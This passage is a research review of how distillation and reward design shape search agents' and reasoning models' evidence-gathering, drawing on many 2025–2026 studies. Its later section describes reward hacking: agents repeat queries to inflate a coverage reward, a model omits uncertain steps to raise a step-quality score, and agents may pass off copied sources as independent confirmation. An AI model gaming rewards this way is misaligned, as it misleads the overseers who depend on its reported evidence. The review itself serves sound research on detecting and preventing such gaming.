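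There is good evidence that students copy habits, and some that particular habits hurt them. The evidence on removing lucky runs is indirect.

### Copied search and stopping habits

The most direct evidence on when models stop searching comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware On-Policy Distillation for Multimodal Agents*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student to imitate a 27-billion-parameter teacher's correct runs on questions that involve images, audio, video and web search. The training runs averaged 3.6 tool calls. On harder test questions, the student averaged 7.8 calls and the teacher 7.9. The student made more calls when questions were harder, so it hadn't memorised a fixed length. The similar averages don't prove that it copied its teacher, though, because it might have made about as many calls before training.

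A better test is to change the teacher's behaviour and see how the student's behaviour changes. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) did this with agents that forecast events, by constraining how the teacher searched across time. Students trained on the constrained runs spread their queries over the widest range of dates. Without the constraint, students tended to search close to the date of the event.

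Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran an even more exact test with small models and synthetic arithmetic problems. Most of these problems state some quantities that the question doesn't need. When every training solution computed only the necessary quantities, the model did the same in 99.9% of its solutions to problems with 15 operations. When every training solution computed everything, the model computed only the necessary quantities in 40% of its solutions, and 38% of the problems had no unnecessary quantities to leave out.

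They also trained a model on a mixture in which a tenth of the solutions were minimal and the rest exhaustive. The model's solutions were minimal 74% of the time, but this includes problems with nothing to leave out. On the other problems, it left out every unnecessary step about 58% of the time, compared with 10% in its training examples. A small share of short runs might similarly have a large effect on a search agent. But the steps skipped here really were unnecessary, and the model always wrote the most likely next token, which can exaggerate a mild preference.

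Student models don't copy their teachers exactly. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that a coding agent used all the kinds of action its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used, but relied more heavily on a few of them. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) shows a student repeating similar, fruitless queries on a task where its teacher, GPT-4.1, made steady progress. A student can therefore develop bad search habits that are mostly absent from its teacher's successful runs.

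### When a copied habit does harm

A stopping habit that works for the teacher may not work for a student that knows less. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the teacher was right on 48% of the questions it answered without a tool call, and the student on only 33%. A teacher that remembers where Composer A was born can safely skip that search, but a student that learns to skip it too may not know the birthplace. *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (2026) makes a related distinction between how complex a question is and how much a particular teacher still has to look up.

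Yang and colleagues also trained a student by on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the questions itself and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. This student kept searching on most of the questions that the imitating student had answered without tools, and it solved 35% of the ones the imitating student had got wrong. The imitating student answered 10.8% of all questions without tools, so roughly 7% of its answers were both wrong and made without tools. Searching further on those questions might have raised its accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points.

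In practice, the second student gained less than that, scoring 40.8% overall compared with 39.6%. It averaged 17.1 calls, and 15.3% of its runs exceeded 40 calls, mostly by repeating searches. This experiment therefore gives only a modest estimate of the harm. It counts only answers given with no tool call, so it misses those given after two searches when five were needed. Some questions may also have been answerable from the image or recording alone.

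*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect from a different habit in mathematics. Two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, solved the same set of about 500,000 problems, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer. They labelled each step as proposing a new approach, continuing the current one, checking something or backtracking. Proposals made up 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's. DeepSeek-R1 also followed one proposal with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss, so it often dropped an idea before working it out.

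The students picked up this habit. On competition problems, a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another than a student trained on gpt-oss's. The DeepSeek-R1 student also sometimes returned to dead ends it had already explored. All four student models did worse when trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions than on gpt-oss's, three of them by about 5 points and the fourth by 21. Training them longer and letting them write more didn't close the gap.

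The two teachers differ in more than branching, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of branching. Li and colleagues therefore also filtered DeepSeek-R1's solutions by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two of the students.

| Training solutions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
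| All of DeepSeek-R1's | 57.4% | 49.5% |
| Without the fifth that branched most | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| Half that branched least | 59.6% | 50.7% |
| Half that branched most | 56.2% | 48.3% |
| Without the longest fifth | 54.5% | 44.4% |
| All of gpt-oss-120b's | 62.7% | 54.6% |

Removing the solutions that branched most helped both students, but it closed less than half of the gap between the teachers. The removed and kept halves may also contain different kinds of problem, since a teacher probably branches more when it is struggling. Removing the longest solutions hurt performance, so the benefit didn't come from training on shorter solutions. Developers who keep only the shortest correct run for each search question could hurt their models in the same way.

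This habit is nearly the opposite of a lucky guess, because the student explores too much rather than too little. But every one of these solutions had passed an answer check, and the student still learned the habit.

### Selecting search runs by behaviour

In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a behavioural filter on search agents. They had found that about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs went wrong early, while the agent was still choosing what to pursue. Successful runs tended to turn vague clues into specific candidates and to move on when a candidate looked weak.

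Two scores measure these behaviours. Suppose a run contains $N$ search queries. A language model sets $c_i = 1$ if query $i$ investigates a specific candidate or another concrete target, and $c_i = 0$ if it is a general search on the clues. Consecutive queries in the same direction form a segment, and $T$ is the number of segments. The candidate-targeted investment rate (CIR) and the search-direction switch rate (SSR) are then

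$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad \text{SSR} = \frac{T-1}{N}.$$

Zhou and colleagues ranked 80,000 raw trajectories by $0.8 \cdot \text{CIR} + 0.2 \cdot \text{SSR}$. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B on all 80,000 and another on the top 10,000. On BC-small, a subset of BrowseComp, the model trained on the top 10,000 trajectories matched or slightly exceeded the model trained on all of them. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, which requires no searching, it scored 43.3%, compared with 26.7% for the model trained on all 80,000.

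The other 70,000 runs therefore added nothing measurable to the model's searching, so the number of runs wasn't limiting it. The experiment doesn't show that the ranking mattered, because it didn't include a model trained on 10,000 randomly chosen runs. Any smaller set might have done as well on BC-small and harmed the model's mathematics less. The gap on the AIME is also only five problems.

"Grounding" in this study also means aiming queries at a named candidate, which is different from having evidence for the answer. Suppose an agent makes one general search for the composer and then four searches that verify Composer A. Its CIR is 0.8 and its SSR is 0.2, for a total of 0.68. Another agent makes one general search, looks up three composers once each, and names the last. Its CIR, SSR and total are all 0.75. The second run ranks higher, though its answer may well be a guess.

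*SmartSearch* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. A model trained on runs that had to pass checks on both their answers and the quality of their queries outperformed one trained on runs that had to pass only the answer check. The better model used 60% as much data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* tested agents that automate model training. The agent trained with the behaviour filter completed at least one successful training run in all 12 settings, while the agent trained with the outcome filter did so in 10.

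### Solutions written with the answer in view

A teacher that sees the answer before writing a solution can produce something like a lucky run, in which the answer is right but the working doesn't establish it. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) deliberately used such solutions because ordinary rejection sampling discards problems the teacher can't solve.

Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, attempted each of 919 competition problems 30 times. If fewer than 15 attempts succeeded, it tried again with the answer in the prompt. If at most one had succeeded, the researchers took failed attempts and found the point in the first third of each where the teacher's uncertainty rose most sharply. They then showed the teacher the answer and had it continue from just before that point.

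Some of the resulting solutions work backwards from the answer or simply announce it. To find them, Zhang and colleagues compute a ratio for each step $s_t$ of a solution to question $q$ with answer $a$:

$$R_t = \frac{\text{PPL}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})}{\text{NLL}(a \mid q, s_{\le t}) + \epsilon}.$$

The numerator, perplexity, measures how surprising the step is to the teacher. The denominator measures the teacher's uncertainty about the answer after reading the step, plus a small constant. A high ratio suggests a surprising step after which the answer is suddenly obvious. The filter excludes the last two steps, scores each solution by the highest ratio among the remaining steps, and discards the fifth with the highest scores.

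The filter made a clear difference to a student with 14 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | With the filter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.4% | 36.5% |
| MATH 500 | 90.6% | 88.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| GPQA | 47.2% | 45.6% |

The 12-point drop on AIME 2024 probably overstates the filter's contribution. Removing the repaired solutions or the staged training order, instead of the filter, lowered that score to about the same level, 42% to 43%. The drops on the other benchmarks, between 1.6 and 4.2 points, are a safer guide to the filter's effect.

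Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 examine 30 solutions from each source. Before filtering, it judged 8 of 30 repaired solutions invalid or reliant on the answer, compared with 3 of 30 after filtering. It found such problems in 17 of 30 discarded solutions, so the filter also removed many sound ones.

This is the best evidence here that removing unsupported reasoning helps a student that learns by imitation. But without the filter, the student still averaged 54.2% across the five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for a student trained only on the teacher's unaided correct solutions. The extra problems and the training order together raised the average more than the bad solutions lowered it.

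The filter would need changes to work on search runs. Once an agent has found the right candidate, the answer is no longer uncertain, so every later step that checks a condition gets a high ratio. The full composer run would probably look more suspicious than the short one.

### Flawed solutions that still teach

Several experiments suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters less than one might expect. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a student model could learn better from a stronger model's solutions, all with wrong final answers, than from correct solutions written by people. This may be because model-written text is closer to what the student would write itself.

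A failed attempt can still contain mostly sound steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 20 failed runs by software agents and classified at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. But it also reports that training on whole failed runs makes agents worse, because they learn to imitate the mistakes.

Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained small models from scratch on reasoning steps that had nothing to do with the problem they accompanied. These models performed about as well as models trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of task. Puduppully and colleagues found the opposite on unfamiliar problems. They trained models on problems with up to 15 operations and also tested them on problems with 20:

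| Training solutions | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% |
| Taken from a different problem | 81.7% | 16.5% |
| None, only the answer | 87.6% | 18.0% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%. Slightly damaging the training solutions did no harm, but models trained on solutions from other problems learned nothing that carried over to longer problems. Even on familiar problems, they did worse than models trained without solutions. Models can therefore learn to answer despite meaningless steps, but this doesn't mean they learn from those steps.

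Results on question answering are just as mixed. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the most accurate student model was trained on incorrect reasoning for one dataset, correct reasoning for another, and no reasoning for a third.

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) show that errors in demonstrations matter while imitation is the only training. As they corrupted more of the examples, accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, and it recovered only after reinforcement learning. That average includes examples with wrong final answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of faulty work that ends in the right answer. Some researchers still conclude that the structure of a demonstration matters more than its content. Misra, Vinod and Dai themselves argue that imitation mainly teaches a model how to lay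 out its work. *Position* (2025), an essay against treating models' intermediate text as thought, cites a study in which a small model improved a great deal by learning from mathematics solutions full of wrong operations.

If student models learn the structure of the solutions they imitate, developers should worry more about lucky runs. Most of these experiments corrupt the content of the steps but leave a solution that looks complete. In the short composer run, every statement drawn from the search results may be true, but three checks are missing. The arithmetic models that copied which quantities to compute are a closer parallel to that run.

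### Whether results from mathematics carry over to agents

A model solving a mathematics problem has all the information from the start, so it may still work out the answer internally if it skips or garbles a step. A search agent that skips the query about Composer A's birthplace never sees the page needed to check it, and it can't reason its way to the fact unless it already remembers it. Missing steps should therefore do more harm to search agents than to models solving mathematics problems.

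Faulty reasoning might do less harm because the search engine returns real pages regardless of what the agent has written. A query based on bad reasoning can still bring up the right biography.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related difference. Training models to judge whether an attempt had succeeded helped them less at finding the first mistake in agent runs than in mathematics. The paper attributes this to agent failures caused by missing actions or insufficient evidence, which leave no clearly invalid step to find.

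### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on lucky and fully verified runs of the same questions. The FORT comparison kept run length equal but changed the questions. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) ran the closest test of selecting runs by behaviour, in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash attempt each question ten times, then chose training sets from these runs in different ways. One method required four behaviours: verifying information across sources, judging how reliable a source is, adapting the search, and recovering from errors. Each set contained about 20,000 steps. The scores are averages over three benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained only by imitation.

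| Training runs | Correct answers in the set | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.7 |
| Random | 40.0% | 12.5 |
| Correct answer | 100% | 12.6 |
| All four behaviours | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| All four behaviours, correct answer | 100% | 11.3 |
| All four behaviours, wrong answer | 0% | 9.3 |

Training on runs filtered by answer scored only 0.1 points higher than training on runs chosen at random. Requiring the four behaviours helped only after reinforcement learning, which reversed the order. Most of these differences are too small to support a firm ranking, and the student model was very weak.

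The behaviour filter also doesn't separate lucky runs from verified ones. A run counts as verifying information if it does so at any step, and 86% of runs in the correct-answer set already did. The short composer run could qualify by checking the conservatory post in a second source, without checking the birthplace.

A proper test would use two correct runs by the same teacher on each question, one with evidence for every condition and one without. One copy of a student model would train on the verified runs and another copy on the lucky ones. Verified runs are usually longer, so the test would also need to match the total amount of text, perhaps by adding redundant searches to the lucky runs. The test questions should include some where a wrong answer meets all but one of the conditions, because skipping checks would cause the most errors on those.

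## What reinforcement learning on answers leaves in place

In reinforcement learning, the student attempts questions itself, so it no longer copies a teacher's stopping points. But a reward for the final answer gives lucky and verified runs the same credit, so a student that already stops early may keep doing so. In the most direct test of this, Sun and colleagues trained copies of one knowledge-graph agent with different rewards and measured how many of the supporting facts each copy retrieved.

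### Questions that carry their evidence

A program can reward an agent for finding evidence only if it has a list of that evidence. Compiling the list for a finished question takes a lot of work, so Sun and colleagues record the evidence while they build the question. They pick an entity from Wikidata, and the model Kimi-K2 writes a simple question with that entity as the answer, plus a formal query and the triples that answer it. Kimi-K2 then replaces a name in the question with a description that the agent will have to look up, and the triples behind the description are added to the list. It does this up to twice per question.

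For example, a question about an airline based at Jomo Kenyatta International Airport could first refer to "the airport named after Jomo Kenyatta" and then to "the airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father". The triples on the final list are always enough to support the answer, though other triples might support it too.

A program then discards questions with parts that an agent could ignore. It finds the shortest path from each named entity to the answer and tests every smaller combination of these paths. If any combination narrows the answer down as far as the whole question does, the question has a shortcut. Suppose the airline must also fly the Embraer 195. If Wikidata listed only one airline with that aircraft, the agent could ignore the airport. This search for smaller identifying subsets is feasible because the graph is a closed database. In an audit of 200 candidate questions,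 the test missed a shortcut in 1.5%. Only 6,588 of the 20,000 starting entities led to a finished question.

### A reward for each new fact

The agent first learns by imitating Kimi-K2's runs. It then trains with GRPO, making four attempts at each question with up to ten queries per attempt. If $\mathcal{S}^*$ is the question's list of supporting triples and $\mathcal{T}(\tau)$ is everything that the run $\tau$ retrieved, its evidence coverage is

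$$\text{Cov}(\tau, \mathcal{S}^*) = \frac{|\mathcal{T}(\tau) \cap \mathcal{S}^*|}{|\mathcal{S}^*|}.$$

The reward has an outcome part, which gives up to 0.7 for the answer and 0.3 if the gold answer appeared in any result. Each turn also earns 0.5 if its action is well formed and runs. The coverage term adds, for turn $t$,

$$r_t = \frac{\left|(\mathcal{T}_t \cap \mathcal{S}^*) \setminus \bigcup_{i<t} \mathcal{T}_i\right|}{|\mathcal{S}^*|},$$

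which is the share of the list that this turn retrieved for the first time.

One test question asks for the airline that has Embraer 195 aircraft and uses the airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father as its base. The answer depends on four facts: the father's identity, the airport named after him, the airline with its hub there, and the aircraft that airline flies. The trained agent used nine queries. The first listed the relations the graph holds for Margaret Kenyatta, and the second followed "father" to Jomo Kenyatta. In training, the second query would have earned 0.25 for coverage. So would the fourth, which found the airport, the seventh, which found Kenya Airways, and the ninth, which listed the airline's aircraft.

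An older agent also answered "Kenya Airways", but it made only one lookup, which linked the airline to the Embraer 195. It supplied the father and the airport from memory, so its coverage would be a quarter.

If both runs came up in training, every turn in them would get an outcome reward of 1, plus 0.5 for being valid. A turn that found a new supporting fact would have a total reward of 1.75, and any other turn 1.5. GRPO here compares individual turns instead of whole runs. In a group of only these two runs, the turns that found new facts would get an advantage of about +1.18 and the others about −0.85.

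The turn that gives the answer would get −0.85 in both runs, so the reward doesn't single out the early stop. Answering gets less reward than a query that brings in a new fact, but a query that only lists relations gets no more than answering does, even if the next query depends on it. Sun and colleagues prove that a run can get the maximum total reward only if its answer is supported, but they acknowledge that training may not find such runs.

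### Coverage under different rewards

All the agents in the table started from the same fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, and the reinforcement learning used the same questions and the same number of attempts. The GTSQA benchmark comes with supporting triples. WikiWebQuestions consists of questions from real users, and a language model helped compile its triples. The figures are averages over three training runs.

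| Training | GTSQA: correct | GTSQA: coverage | WikiWebQuestions: correct | WikiWebQuestions: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 46.2% | 49.9% | 70.1% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without the coverage term | 47.0% | 51.4% | 74.4% | 72.9% |
| With a language model's score instead of coverage | 48.3% | 53.4% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| With the coverage term | 50.5% | 58.6% | 76.9% | 78.3% |

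Reinforcement learning without the coverage term raised coverage on GTSQA by only 1.6 points, and adding the term raised it by another 7.2. On WikiWebQuestions, training without the term raised the share of correct answers by 4.3 points but coverage by only 2.3. Repeated training runs differed by well under a point, so chance doesn't explain the effect of the coverage term.

The reward in the second row covers valid queries and getting the gold answer into the results, as well as the answer itself. An agent rewarded for the answer alone would have even less reason to look up supporting facts.

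Using the language model's score improved coverage much less than counting triples did. Sun and colleagues suggest that the score reflects how plausible the reasoning sounds. A judge told to look for evidence on each condition might do better, but they didn't test one.

Coverage in this table is averaged over all questions, including those the agent answered incorrectly. It therefore doesn't show how many correct answers were still unsupported after training, and some of the increase may come from questions the agent had previously failed. Even the best agent missed about 41% of the listed triples on GTSQA.

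Rewarding coverage seems to have helped most on questions whose answers depended on more facts. Sun and colleagues compared their agent with KG-R1, an earlier design that they retrained on the same data with rewards for answers and valid actions. Their agent led by 1.4 points on one-step questions and by 6.0 points on questions that combine a three-step chain with a separate condition, but by only 2.0 points on four-step chains.

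### Flawed successes in mathematics

Ding and colleagues studied a similar problem in mathematics. Using Qwen3-32B as a judge, they found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct solutions from three models. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

There was some reason to expect the flawed share to fall, because it was lower on problems that a model solved often. But in the real training run, getting better at problems didn't bring the same improvement in reasoning.

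Ding and colleagues argue that flawed solutions that reach the right answer help early in training and do harm later. A model that can't yet write a sound solution can still learn something from them, but once it can, they compete with sound solutions for the same reward. In a trial that scored these flawed solutions as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but finished well ahead on the 2024 AIME competition.

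The FAPO method builds this change of role into the reward. A sound solution with the right answer gets 1, a flawed solution with the right answer gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −1. If $a$ is the share of sound solutions in a group and $b$ the share of wrong answers, the average reward is $a - b$. A flawed success is therefore above average while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and below it once the reverse is true. The table shows the advantages for three groups of eight attempts.

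| Sound, flawed, wrong | Advantage if sound | If flawed but right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 2, 2, 4 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4, 2, 2 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 42.4% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 38.9% for one trained on answers alone. On the 2025 AIME, the scores were 33.5% and 29.5%. The flawed share of the model's correct answers fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on the 2024 test and from 10.9% to 1.7% on the 2025 test. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, that share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%.

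Those shares come from Qwen3-32B, which also labelled the training data for the smaller judge used in the reward, so the FAPO model may partly have learned to satisfy this kind of judge. In a small manual check, though, people also found flaws in fewer of the FAPO model's correct answers (9 of 60) than the ordinary model's (15 of 60).

The evidence that flawed successes help early is weaker. Ding and colleagues varied when training starts to penalize the 7-billion-parameter model's flawed successes. The model scored 34.6 when the penalty began once sound solutions outnumbered wrong answers two to one, 36.8 when it began once the two were equal in number, and 39.6 when it began once there were half as many sound solutions as wrong answers. Training on answers alone gave 32.1. The earliest penalty gave the best score, which suggests that any early benefit is short-lived. However, the penalties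 listed for these settings don't match the paper's formula, so it isn't certain what each model was trained on.

### When an answer reward favours sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues proved that answer rewards make sound reasoning more likely on average, which supports a more optimistic view. They also proposed a stricter measure of success, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning. Training on answers improved the models by this measure too.

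This is compatible with what Ding and colleagues observed. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 60% while 30% of its correct answers still come from flawed reasoning. Correct answers reached by sound reasoning then rise from 28% to 42% of all attempts, and those reached by flawed reasoning rise from 12% to 18%. Sound reasoning has become more common, as the proof implies, but a correct answer is no more likely to come from it than before. A developer who collected the model's correct runs as training data would find the same share of them flawed.

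Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about answer rewards in *Beyond Correctness*. In one of their examples, a model has to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model first weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which would not balance even if all four were genuine. The rest of the solution depends on this weighing, but the final answer, two weighings, is right and earns the full reward. With Claude as the judge, they found flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct answers in a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

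Their argument starts from the expected reward. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt reasons soundly, and assume that sound reasoning always succeeds. Let $g$ be the chance that any other attempt is right. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = s + (1-s)\,g.$$

If $g$ stays fixed, the model can get more reward only by reasoning soundly more often, as in the proof by Wen and colleagues. But training can also raise $g$ by teaching the model to guess better. In the audit of search agents with a ledger of conditions, Tongyi DeepResearch had $s \approx 0.38$ and $g \approx 0.31$. Raising $s$ by 0.10 would lift its accuracy by about 6.9 points, and raising $g$ by 0.10 would lift it by 6.2, so an answer reward favours better verification only slightly over better guessing. On a hard question with $s = 0.05$ and $g = 0.10$, raising $g$ would increase the reward slightly more than raising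 $s$ by the same amount.

*Can David Beat Goliath?* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where answer rewards taught small agents not to search at all, which it calls retrieval collapse. When none of a model's attempts finds the necessary documents, the only correct answers are ones given without them, and training reinforces those. Another team's released training log for a 1.5-billion-parameter model ends with no valid searches per attempt, even though the team used thousands of attempts per update. That model scored 24.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, compared with 4.3% for an untrained model answering directly. On the harder MuSiQue questions, it scored 2.2%, compared with the untrained model's 2.6%. Some of the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA may come from learning the expected answer format, but none of it can come from better searching.

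The optimistic result should therefore hold best where guesses rarely work and the model's reasoning is already sound fairly often, as on moderately difficult mathematics problems with numerical answers. Multiple-choice questions are easier to guess, which may be why the flawed share on GPQA hardly changed.

Search questions fall somewhere in between. An answer reward teaches an agent to look for a candidate when it has no other way to find one, but it rewards checking that candidate only when the check exposes a mistake. If an agent's first serious candidate is right 80% of the time, further checks can change the reward in at most 20% of its runs, and only if the agent then finds a better candidate. Such a weak incentive should raise coverage only slightly, which is what Sun and colleagues measured without their coverage term.

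### What other evidence rewards pay for

Most web questions don't come with a list of supporting triples, so developers have found other things to reward.

*ABSeeker* scores every step of a run against the question's clues, using the same model that recovered those clues by searching backwards from the answer. Each step starts at 1.0. It gains 0.8 for finding or verifying a clue and 0.4 for ruling out a wrong candidate, and it loses 0.8 for dismissing a correct clue. The final step gains or loses 1.0 depending on whether the answer is correct, and all scores stay between 0 and 2. Useful steps in failed runs therefore get credit too. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with these scores answered 37.3% of BrowseComp questions correctly. An agent trained from the same starting point but rewarded only for correct answers reached 33.5%, and it also did worse on the four other benchmarks. These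 results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether the better agent verified more of its answers.

In Han and colleagues' method, half of the reward is the share of the required documents that the agent retrieves. To test the parts of the method, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on HotpotQA questions, for which people had already marked the supporting documents. With the full method, which also resumes promising attempts partway through, the agent averaged 22.0% over six benchmarks. It averaged 20.0% without resuming attempts and 16.5% without the document reward as well, so the document reward added about 3.5 points. The full method averaged 22.6% with questions that a program had built from chains of linked Wikipedia articles, so it doesn't depend on people marking the evidence. An agent trained on answers with the same small budget made no searches. The agent trained on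 HotpotQA with the full method made about three per question, but it retrieved every required document for only 31.6% of HotpotQA questions and 8.2% of MuSiQue questions.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, pay for dependence on the evidence. They delete the search results from a finished run, have the model answer again, and note whether the answer changes. They also test whether the model can answer without searching. Doing this for every run would be slow, so they train two small predictors on the model's internal activations and refit them as the model changes. If $d$ is the predicted chance that the answer depends on the results and $b$ the predicted chance that the model could answer unaided, a correct answer earns

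$$1 + \lambda\, d\,(1-b) - \eta\,[\text{more than one search}] \quad \text{after searching}, \qquad 1 + \alpha\, b \quad \text{without searching},$$

where $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are fixed weights.

This reward suits an assistant that should search only when it needs to, but it doesn't fit well with the rule that every condition needs evidence. In the full composer run, Composer A comes up early, and the later checks confirm it. Deleting their results wouldn't necessarily change the answer, and the extra searches would incur the penalty. The short run, with its single search, could well earn a higher reward.

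The penalty did not hurt accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' tests. When they removed it, their smaller agent searched more on 2WikiMultiHopQA (3.6 times per question instead of 2.8) but answered fewer questions correctly (33.8% instead of 36.8%). They also had people check 600 questions, and 36.0% of the agent's answers were both correct and supported. An agent rewarded by GPT-5, which scored runs for evidence support, reached 35.5%. A language model can therefore provide a useful reward when instructed to look at the evidence, despite the weak result in the knowledge-graph experiment.

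Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, reward an answer for how it handles its sources. A judge checks up to six conditions in order: the main claim cites a relevant document, at least two sources support the claim, those sources are independent, and the answer identifies conflicts between sources, attributes them, and weighs them sensibly. The score is the number of the first condition the answer fails, or 7 if it passes all six. They trained a model to write answers from fixed search results, with this score as the only reward. The answers' average score from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

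| Reward | What it pays for | Likely effect on the short composer run |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Supporting facts, each counted once | Loses the coverage credit for three conditions |
| *ABSeeker* | Steps that find or verify clues | Earns credit for two conditions, with no penalty for the other three |
| Han and colleagues | Share of the required documents retrieved | Loses credit for every required document it never retrieved |
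| Cheng and colleagues | Dependence on search results, with few searches | May earn more than the full run |
| Zhao and colleagues | Independent sources and treatment of conflicts | Scores low for using one source, whatever it left unchecked |

Only the rewards based on a complete list of facts or documents penalize the agent for never looking into a condition. These rewards need questions whose evidence is known in advance, which is easy to arrange in a database or a fixed collection but much harder on the open web.

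### How agents game evidence rewards

A small change in how a reward counts evidence can defeat the reward's purpose, because an agent learns whatever raises its score. Sun and colleagues showed this by rewarding every retrieval of a supporting triple instead of only the first. On a question with four supporting facts, an agent that ran the same successful query nine times would score 2.25 for coverage, while one that found all four facts once would score 1. They also tried giving the whole coverage reward to the final turn.

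| How the coverage reward counts on GTSQA | Correct | Coverage | Queries that repeat a known fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First retrieval only | 50.5% | 58.6% | 8.6% |
| Every retrieval | 47.0% | 52.2% | 29.4% |
| Total paid at the final turn | 46.7% | 54.3% | 11.8% |

Rewarding every retrieval more than tripled the share of duplicate queries. Accuracy was the same as with no coverage term, and coverage was less than a point higher. Giving the reward at the end caused few duplicates but also did not improve accuracy, probably because the queries that found the evidence got no more credit than the ones that didn't.

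The published rubric for *ABSeeker* rewards a step with 0.8 for verifying a clue even if an earlier step has already verified it. Agents trained with this rubric also took more steps than agents trained on answers. The extra steps may be useful checks, and *ABSeeker* doesn't report how many were repeats, but a developer who uses such a rubric should count the repeats.

An agent rewarded for the quality of what it writes can cheat in a different way, by leaving things out. Ding and colleagues tried rewarding their mathematics model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps, and its scores rose faster at first and then stalled. A search agent rewarded for the share of its claims that have evidence could do the same by omitting Composer A's birthplace. The reward has to start from the question's list of conditions,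 which the agent can't shorten.

Ye and colleagues try to limit gaming by keeping the judge's score out of the reward. They generate more solutions than they need, rank the correct ones by a model's ratings of their steps, and train on the higher-ranked ones with an ordinary answer reward. In their sample, dropping the lower half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed 50%, so the ranking helped only moderately. About 18% of the remaining solutions would still be flawed, down from 26%.

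Even when a reward counts each fact only once, an agent can earn it for evidence it never uses. Coverage rises as soon as a triple or a document enters the record, whether or not the agent reads it. Han and colleagues' measure also has no penalty for irrelevant documents, so an agent could raise its score with broad searches that return a lot of text. Their agent doesn't seem to have done much of this. Of its searches on HotpotQA, 9.8% came after it already had all the required documents.

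Counting sources has a similar weakness, because several pages can repeat one original. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 runs from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed a check on the final answer. In 33.2% of them, the answer cited several web addresses that traced to the same source. If three websites copy one mistaken biography of Composer A, an agent can cite all three for the birthplace and appear to have confirmed it.

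A reward for independent sources could teach an agent to present such copies as separate confirmation. To detect this, Zhao and colleagues set apart the questions whose supporting documents all go back to one source. No honest answer to these questions can score above 3, so a higher score means either the judge made a mistake or the model has learned to pass off copies as independent evidence.
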